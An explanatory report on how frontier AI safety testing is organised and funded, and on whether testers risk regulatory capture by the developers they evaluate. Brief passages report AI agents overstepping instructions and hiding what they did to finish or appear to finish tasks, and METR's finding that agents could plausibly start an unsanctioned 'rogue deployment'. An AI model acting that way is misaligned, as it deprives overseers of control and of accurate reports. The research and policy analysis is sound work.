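# Regulatory capture and self-sustaining institutions in AI safety testing and the race for computing power

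## Who tests frontier AI, who pays for it and what the law requires

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write software, answer questions across the sciences and, working as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are usually called frontier developers. The abilities that make these models useful can also do harm. A model that can help with chemistry may help someone make a poison, and its ability to find software flaws can help criminals break into computer systems. Since about 2023, a small sector has developed to test for such dangers, usually before a model's public release. It consists of teams inside the developers, some nonprofits, some commercial firms and a handful of government offices.

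### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, or whether the protections around it work. DualChem, a chemistry test that the data company Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre, is among the simplest. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions that experts selected and PhD-level reviewers checked. The questions are "dual-use". For example, someone who asks how to synthesise a protein may want to make a good material or a bad one, and the procedure is much the same. The aim is to estimate "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the person already knows.

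Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the questions. They generally answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The researchers also found that models which identified a question as risky still answered it in most cases. Scale kept the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the ability being tested. Even so, the scores are indirect evidence, because they measure knowledge of chemistry, and a beginner with a correct answer still has to make it work in a lab.

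Other evaluations resemble work more than exams. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, helped build one in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current agents complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks. METR also collects incidents in which agents overstepped their instructions or hid what they had done. It found that agents routinely did this on hard tasks to finish, or to appear to finish.

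Test results are supposed to inform the decision to release a model. How they do so is set out in the developer's safety framework, a published policy saying which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Broadly, the developer names a level of ability that would worry it, such as being able to give a novice real help towards a chemical weapon. Its staff, sometimes with outsiders, then test the new model against that level. If the model doesn't reach it, the developer can release the model with ordinary protections. If it does, the developer has to add stronger ones, such as filters on dangerous requests or limits on who may use the model, and check that they work, or else hold the model back. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, treats that decision as responsible but also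 as a reminder of how much depends on a few executives.

METR helped invent this arrangement, setting out its basic components in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". By February 2025, METR's *Updates* listed published policies from eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Developers write these policies themselves and can revise them, as several have.

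### Who does the testing

Frontier AI developers do most of the testing themselves. The company pays the testers, who see the model earliest and in the most detail, and management decides how much authority they have over a release. According to Hatheway, most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

Outside evaluators are separate organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. The best known is METR, which is funded by donations from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, wealthy individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. METR has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of models, in the form of what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens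 are the units of text in which companies measure and bill the use of a model). At METR's scale, this free use is worth a good deal.

Testers get access by agreement with each company. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies use them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher also spent three weeks working inside Anthropic to test its monitoring of agents.

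The other nonprofits are more specialised. SecureBio focuses on biological weapons and pandemics, and Transluce builds tools to examine how models behave and why. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that started in London, is known for testing whether models deceive the people in charge of them. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that outsiders should test models during training, since a model can do damage inside the company before it is released.

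Commercial evaluators sell the same kind of work. Faculty, a British AI company, tests models for developers and governments. Vals AI, in San Francisco, measures models on professional tasks in fields such as law and finance. Their income comes from customers, who may include the developer of the model being tested. The work can involve unusual costs. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which a model must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. To do that responsibly, Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 apiece, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

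None of these outsiders, nonprofit or commercial, can make a developer give them access. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Testers in the same article described getting days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get, through a single connection that they shared with other testers and that cut them off after a set amount of use. The Associated Press reported, in a story that La Nación (2026) carried at length, that the leading companies promote independent evaluation firms but can limit their access and dispense with their evaluations.

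### The government bodies

Governments might seem to be in a stronger position. In the United States and Britain they mostly are not.

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by autumn 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise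 block.

A presidential order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, kept the arrangement voluntary. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Officials finalised the detailed framework in August, but the White House had not published it when CBS News reported on it that September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

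Britain's AI Security Institute is larger and has a similar weakness. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its *About* page lists £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider it highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. They also point out that it cannot legally compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill.

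A third party can upset that, as events in autumn 2026 showed. In September the institute published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, only organisations inside the US could use Mythos 5.1, one of the company's newest models. The same month, the White House was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation after all, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as cautioning that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

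The exception is the EU AI Office, a publicly funded department of the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, get access to the model to evaluate it, and impose fines. These powers took effect in August 2026.

### How small the sector is

METR has far less money than Meta, one of the companies it has examined. METR's tax filing for 2024, which ProPublica reproduces under *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows $13.6 million in contributions and $8.2 million in spending. Meta reported revenue of about $164.5 billion for the same year, so it took in the equivalent of METR's annual contributions roughly every 45 minutes. Most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising and has little to do with frontier models, but the company can spend it on them.

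Donors have since become much more generous. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic funding initiative. A year later, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). In August 2026, it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, more than five times the contributions of 2024. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, since commitments are promises and may cover several years of spending.

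The American centre has a much smaller budget than its British counterpart. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) proposes a smaller rise, from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The centre's allocation is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The gap may widen, because in October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

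METR's six months of commitments and a year's funding for the American and British institutes total about $160 million. That excludes the smaller evaluators, the EU AI Office and everything the developers spend on their own testers, for which no comparable figure exists.

### Compute

Much of the imbalance is due to compute, which means both the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation they perform. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its output, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. California's law on frontier models applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A good AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would take more than 3,000 years to perform that many. A hundred thousand chips could do it in under twelve days at full speed, but large clusters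 never run at full speed, so it would take longer in practice. At around $30,000 each, those chips would cost $3 billion, not including the building, the network or the power.

Spending on compute continues after training, because a model uses compute every time it answers, including when it answers testers. An agent may work on one test problem for hours, and evaluators repeat each problem many times, since the agent may fail once and succeed on the next try. A tester with a small budget can therefore miss an ability that the model has. Britain's institute warned of this in a July 2026 briefing, which MLex summarised in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute said that estimates of a model's hacking ability make sense only alongside the compute budget behind them, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Private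 owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, according to Hatheway. The British institute is unusual in having priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public compute. METR relies partly on free tokens from the companies it studies.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, four laws matter most. Two of them have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Applies | What large frontier developers must do |
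| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |
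| European Union, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, assess and reduce their "systemic risks" and report serious incidents |

The American laws mainly require AI companies to write and publish a safety policy and to report safety incidents. Companies largely decide what the policy contains, and none of the laws requires them to show a model to METR, CAISI or any other tester before release. Illinois will be the first state to require audits of these companies, and Congress is considering bills that would go further.

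Nearly everyone who tests a frontier model does so at the invitation of the company that built it, and the testers are acquiring their own budgets, staff and donors. One question is whether these arrangements serve the public or the companies being tested. The study of regulatory capture grew out of that question in industries far older than AI. Another is whether the arrangements would end if they were no longer needed. Institutions that would continue anyway might be called self-sustaining.

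## What regulatory capture is and what would prove it

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers the rules or oversight it is subject to away from the public interest and towards its own. Researchers who have looked closely have mostly found partial capture, which is much harder to prove than the complete control the word suggests.

### From the railways to Stigler

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railways. Five years later Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon be attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish it. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost entirely in name. He expected it to adopt the railways' view as it aged, and so become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have often quoted the letter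 as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected capture.

The letter did inspire some of the first academic accounts. In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington published an article on the commission's "marasmus", a medical word for wasting away. He argued that it had come to rely on the railways for political support and was protecting them against trucks and barges. In 1955 Marver Bernstein turned this into a general life cycle for regulatory commissions, which begins with a campaign against some abuse. A young commission is combative but inexperienced, and the companies outmatch it. Then the public loses interest, and the commission, now dealing mainly with the industry, starts to avoid conflict with it. In old age it mostly defends the existing arrangements.

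This may describe some agencies well, but agencies don't have to change in one direction as they age. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine safety in which enforcement varied with the political leadership and how much the public cared about mine accidents.

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, is the best-known and most sweeping version of the idea. It argues that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the rules work mainly for its benefit from the start, whereas Bernstein's commissions started out on the public's side. The industry may want money from the state, control over who enters the business, restrictions on substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler's main example was the American limit on oil imports, which officials justified on grounds of national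 defence and which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more. He reckoned that refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner.

Voters put up with this because $5 billion came to about $25 a year for each American, too little for most people to study the policy, let alone fight it. A refiner had far more at stake. Small groups with a lot to gain tend to organise more than large groups whose members each have a little to lose.

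Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when the railways were fighting this new competitor. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railway journeys were long (so trucks competed less) and where the roads were good. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck serving one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck serving two or more, and so competing with the railway, could carry only 7,000. That rule is hard to explain without the railways' influence. The pattern across states is weaker evidence, since a correlation between rules and interests doesn't show who asked for the rules. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) thought the economists' version of capture the most promising one, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

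### Peltzman's model

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put Stigler's argument into mathematics and came out with a milder conclusion. The regulator in the model wants as much political support as possible. If there are N voters and n of them gain from a rule, the regulator's majority is

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

where f is the net probability that someone who gains will support the regulator, and h is the net probability that someone who loses will oppose it. Both depend on how much is at stake. Moving more money from the losers to the winners raises f, but it also raises h, and at some point the next dollar costs more support than it brings. A regulator who wants support stops there. So even an industry that gets all the benefits of regulation gets less than a well-run private cartel would.

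For a regulator that sets a price, the reasoning takes a simpler form. Write support as M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because customers vote, and rises with profit, because the industry rewards its friends. Profit itself depends on the price. The regulator picks the price at which a small change no longer gains any support:

M_p + M_π · π′(p) = 0

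Here M_p, which is negative, is the direct effect of a slightly higher price on support. M_π is the support that an extra dollar of profit brings, and π′(p) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price. The two terms can cancel only if π′(p) is positive, so profit is still rising at the price the regulator picks. A monopolist would keep raising the price until profit stopped rising, so the regulator's price is below the monopoly price.

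The regulated price will usually be above the competitive price too, though this requires a further assumption. At the competitive price, which just covers cost, a small increase takes about a dollar from customers for every dollar it gives the industry. The regulator will allow the increase if the industry rewards it more for a dollar gained than customers punish it for a dollar lost. Stigler's point about small groups is a reason to expect that the industry will.

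Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. Competition would bring the price down to $20, and a monopolist would charge $60. If the regulator gives a dollar of profit three times the weight of a dollar of benefit to customers, it will prefer a price of $52. With a weight of one and a half, it will prefer $40. No finite weight raises the price to $60, because near that price a further increase adds little profit compared with what customers lose. Going from $52 to $60 earns the industry $64 and costs customers $352.

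Capture is therefore a matter of degree. A regulator that settles on $25 and one that settles on $55 have both given way to the industry, but calling them both "captured" hides how much each conceded, which is most of what matters.

Peltzman wrote about prices, but the strictness of safety testing, s, can take the place of p. Support now rises with strictness, since the public wants to be safe, while profit falls, since testing costs money and delays products. The regulator tightens the tests until

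M_s + M_π · π′(s) = 0

that is, until the public support it would gain by going further equals the industry support it would lose. If testing is purely a cost to the companies, the result lies somewhere between no testing and the strictness that the public would choose.

Strictness is harder to notice than price, because hardly anyone outside the field can tell a thorough test of an AI model from a superficial one. M_s may therefore be close to zero for years and then jump after an accident. Until then, a regulator can relax its tests without losing much political support, as long as it still appears to be testing. Some testing may also raise a company's profit, for example by reassuring customers, in which case the company will want a certain amount of it.

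Peltzman's model assumes that the regulator knows what it needs to know about the industry. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in 1991. In their model, Congress wants to pay a regulated firm no more than necessary but doesn't know the firm's costs. An agency sometimes finds proof that the costs are low. The firm would lose money if the agency reported this, so it has a reason to offer the agency something, perhaps future jobs, for claiming to have found nothing. Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting. It can also change the firm's contract so that the firm gains less from the secret and has less to offer the agency. The same problem arises in safety testing, because a tester that kept quiet about a danger will publish the same report as one that found none.

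### Weak, strong and corrosive capture

If capture comes in degrees, a captured rule may still be worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the damage that capture does to it. They call capture weak if B − K − C is still large enough to make the regulation worth having, and strong if it isn't. Suppose a testing programme prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $30 million. If capture destroys $20 million of the benefit, the public is still $50 million better off with the programme. If it destroys $80 million, the public would do better to scrap the programme or start again. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

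Stigler worried mostly about industries obtaining rules, but companies can also use their influence to weaken or prevent rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The law may remain in force while the regulator interprets it narrowly, inspects less or stops imposing fines. As a plausible but unproven case, Carpenter and Moss cite two federal banking regulators that asserted preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, ruling that federal law overrode state mortgage laws for the banks and thrifts they supervised.

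Corrosive capture is probably now the more common kind. Many modern health, safety and environmental rules apply to a wide range of industries, and companies can agree more easily on fewer rules than on rules that help some of them at the expense of others.

The distinction affects the remedy. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses Stigler's argument to oppose laws written specially for AI. Dickinson argues that big technology companies will shape such laws to suit themselves, so legislators should mostly rely on general law on harm, fraud and contracts. That follows if capture is usually strong. If it's usually weak, an imperfect AI law could still be better than none. And if the companies mainly want to avoid regulation, leaving the law alone may be what they were lobbying for. Dickinson also argues that legislators can't predict where a technology is going, an objection that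 doesn't depend on capture.

### The standard of proof

For a claim of capture to succeed, Carpenter and Moss require

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong (their word is "defeasible");
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry that was meant to bring about the shift, and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

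Many accusations of capture identify only a motive and a beneficiary. That isn't enough to prove capture, because almost any rule moves money from some people to others. As the economist Roger Noll observed, anyone who looks for the winners is virtually certain to find some. Requiring a falsifiable account of the public interest also prevents accusers from simply assuming that whatever the industry likes is bad for everyone else.

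Carpenter and Moss set a very high standard for proving capture. The American case that comes closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could fly where. Stigler noted that the board hadn't allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate subcommittee that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. Carpenter and Moss still think that proof of the airlines' own part in this remains elusive. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but think false diagnoses are currently the more common mistake.

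That standard seems right for a verdict, especially one that might lead to an agency's closure, but too strict for a precaution. A government doesn't need to prove capture before it forbids safety testers to own shares in the companies they test.

### What capture is not

Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy, and capture is one possible result. Lobbying may well improve a rule instead, for example when a company explains to officials how its product works. Bribery is one method of capture, though Moss and Carpenter think it is rare in the United States, where unspoken exchanges involving campaign money or future jobs are more typical. Capture means a consistent or repeated bias, so one bribe for one permit is a crime but does not amount to capture.

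A regulator that agrees with an industry is easily mistaken for a captured one. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the range of frequencies open to broadcasters, which left less room for new stations. Scholars long treated this as a classic case of capture because the existing stations gained. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence of improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision as a way to keep costs down and reception good.

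Regulators can also fail without being captured. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, critics accused the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, of being a rubber stamp for BP. Christopher Carrigan studied the agency and found that the industry did influence it. But voters and elected legislators had pushed it in the same direction, and legislators had given it aims that were hard to reconcile. New staff with stricter ethics would not have solved that problem.

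Some cases are hard to judge even with this standard. Suppose a frontier developer backs a law requiring every developer to report serious safety incidents. It already has a reporting system, so the law costs it little and costs its rivals more. If the public also gains, this isn't capture. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman has come to think something similar about medicine. In his view, requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective may be good for health on balance, even though large companies handle the cost far better than small ones.

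The answer may change if the company offered its support in exchange for removing a stricter provision, such as compulsory outside testing. The public would still be better off than with no law, but it may be worse off than under the original bill, and the company would have deliberately brought that about. Anyone who alleges capture has to say which comparison they mean and defend it.

A regulator may also be lenient because it lacks staff. If the American government's thinly funded AI testing centre missed a dangerous ability because it couldn't afford to look for it, that would be a failure of funding, unless AI companies had lobbied Congress to keep the centre small so that it would miss things, which would make it corrosive capture. The test results would look the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to find out who argued against a larger budget, what they said in private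 and whether they influenced the vote.

Some officials sincerely adopt the industry's outlook, which researchers call cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if the companies set out to shape that outlook and the public is worse off as a result.

### Two studies of AI

Academic research on the capture of AI policy is still limited, and most of the evidence comes from two studies. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, held in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what the industry wanted, then showed a table of methods of influence and asked which ones mattered. Two of the researchers independently sorted the answers into categories.

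In 15 of the interviews, the experts pointed to agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Most of the experts did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared corrosive capture, meaning weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought it wasn't yet a goal because AI developers had not managed to commercialise their products, a reason that is now out of date.

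The sample was small and not random, and it left out people at the companies that build general-purpose models, who might have described their aims differently. Showing people a list of methods probably encouraged them to recognise the methods on it. The interviews took place before the American state laws on frontier models, so the experts could say almost nothing about enforcement. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that capture has already happened.

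The interviews also show why the public interest makes capture so hard to prove. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. Some described industry attempts to narrow the EU's AI Act by raising the amount of compute above which a model counts as advanced. Drafts and lobbying records could show that companies wanted this and worked for it. But whether a higher threshold harms the public depends on how dangerous the models just below it are, and on how much weight innovation deserves against safety, a kind of trade-off the experts disagreed about.

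*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and political donations to breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection that researchers had built up while discussing the subject and 75 from Reuters coverage around the international AI summits and the EU negotiations between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances in 89 of the articles. Nearly half of the 100 articles also reported an argument that served to justify the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

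Two people read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35, so the categories leave a lot to judgment. The choice of articles also mattered. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Much lobbying happens in private and never becomes news, so the low figure doesn't mean that lobbying is rare.

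Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. They counted 249 "instances", each a reported use of a mechanism, whether or not it changed any policy or left the public worse off. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. The instances support the narrower claim that news about AI regulation very often describes companies trying to shape the rules, arguing against them or ignoring them.

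## When the tester depends on the company tested

A company can make its tester dependent by paying it, choosing it, deciding what it sees, or controlling what it publishes. A tester that takes no money from the company can still depend on it in the other three ways, though arguments about independence usually focus on pay.

Researchers know most about the client-pays model, in which a company chooses and pays whoever judges it. Companies hire financial auditors this way, and most bond issuers hire credit rating agencies this way. The arrangement can produce lenient verdicts even if no client asks for them, because a tester can guess what the client would like. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call that capture, since the industry has done nothing to bring it about, but the public still gets an unreliable test.

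### What an honest verdict costs

Suppose a tester finds that a client's product is unsafe. It can report this, or it can pass the product anyway. The tester thinks that a harsh verdict would lose it the client with probability 0.4. The client pays $1 million a year and would otherwise stay for another five years, so the expected cost of honesty is

0.4 × 5 × $1 million = $2 million

A false pass has a cost too, because someone may expose it. If the chance of that is 0.1, and exposure would cost the tester $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, the expected cost is

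0.1 × $10 million = $1 million

The tester is $1 million better off passing the product. In general, if p is the chance of losing the client, V the client's value, q the chance of exposure and L the loss that exposure brings, leniency pays whenever

p·V > q·L

The sum leaves out conscience and professional pride, which would lead many testers to report the failure anyway. But testers more often face subtler decisions than whether to give a false pass, such as how to word a criticism or whether to give the client the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result. Nobody could easily prove such a decision wrong, so q is close to zero, and even a small risk of losing the client can be enough to sway the tester.

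If a regulator instead picks the tester at random each year and pays it from a common fund, the tester's chance of getting the same client next year no longer depends on what it reports. That removes the $2 million from the calculation and leaves the $1 million, so honesty becomes the more profitable choice. Checking the tester's work also helps. If clients still chose their testers, the regulator would have to raise the chance of exposure above 0.2 to make honesty worthwhile.

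Competition can make this worse, because a client with a dozen other testers to choose from is more likely to leave after a harsh verdict. If p rises to 0.8, honesty costs the tester $4 million, and the chance of exposure would have to exceed 0.4.

V can be something other than money. A nonprofit that studies AI models may value access to the next model more than any fee.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

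The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for only some plants, as described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

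The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. About half, picked at random, kept the old system. The others were each randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians later repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings proved in those checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit on particulates, the fine solids in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new terms were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so better firms can't explain the difference. Plants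 audited under the new terms also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It also didn't change access or publication. Plants already had to let an auditor in and the regulator already received the reports, but neither is generally true of AI.

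### Who pays the rating agencies

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The large American agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, while both agencies graded many of the same bonds.

John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) used this gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While investors still paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. Once issuers paid both, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's helps rule out the possibility that bonds had simply become safer. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees, where it had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, and for lower-quality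 bonds, whose issuers most needed the help.

This evidence comes from one change at one agency, and S&P may have revised its methods around the same time. The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too severe before. Still, an innocent explanation would have to account for why ratings rose only for those bonds.

### Competition among testers

Regulators who disliked the dominance of Moody's and S&P often called for more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, expanded around the turn of the century. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) compared industries where Fitch gained a large market share with those where it gained less. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had grown more. Their ratings also became worse at predicting which borrowers would default, which is stronger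 evidence of a decline in quality than the higher ratings alone.

The Fitch case is weaker evidence than it first looks, because Fitch didn't choose its industries at random. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries.

Vehicle emissions tests provide a much larger set of data. In New York State, owners choose which private station tests their vehicle. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which is the probability p in the worked example. The state limited what stations could charge, so they couldn't attract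 many drivers with a lower price, and a reputation for leniency was one of the few other things they could offer. The study was observational, unlike the experiment by Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, but the drivers' behaviour fits the explanation that stations pass cars to keep customers well.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began rating the same companies. Egan-Jones had no issuers to please, and its ratings made it easier to notice when S&P was being generous. An additional tester will probably improve standards if its customers are the people who rely on its verdicts, but may lower them if its customers are the companies it tests.

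AI testing needs more evaluators because the sector is small. But if developers continue to choose who tests them, a larger sector could be more lenient.

### What METR depends on

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this arrangement is not independence, because tokens are the main product these companies sell and METR could resell its supply for many millions of dollars, though Gyges is sure it never would.

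The objection is partly right. When METR uses a company's tokens to test that company's model, the tokens are more like access given to an inspector than a fee. But METR also uses them for its research and engineering, and would have to buy replacements if the company stopped supplying them. With its new donations, METR could presumably now afford some of these.

Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND Corporation programme, which got the money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof. Even if this is true, it would matter mainly if the donors were likely to withdraw their support after a harsh report on Anthropic, and Gyges offers no evidence of that. Gyges considers the personal ties between METR's staff and Anthropic's the most serious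 problem.

METR's dependence on companies for access is much clearer. When it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It never saw the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, and it couldn't fine-tune (further train) the versions it did see to bring out hidden abilities. METR later asked people not to describe this work as an audit or as meaningful oversight.

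METR's terms have improved a great deal since then, but it still works by invitation. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected some of its judgement calls, including how readily it contested redactions.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. He said they should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Within days, OpenAI agreed that such evaluators should have "editorial independence".

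In October, Reuters reported that both companies had privately been seeking a good deal of control. The companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of these people said that by 8 October Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have softened. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

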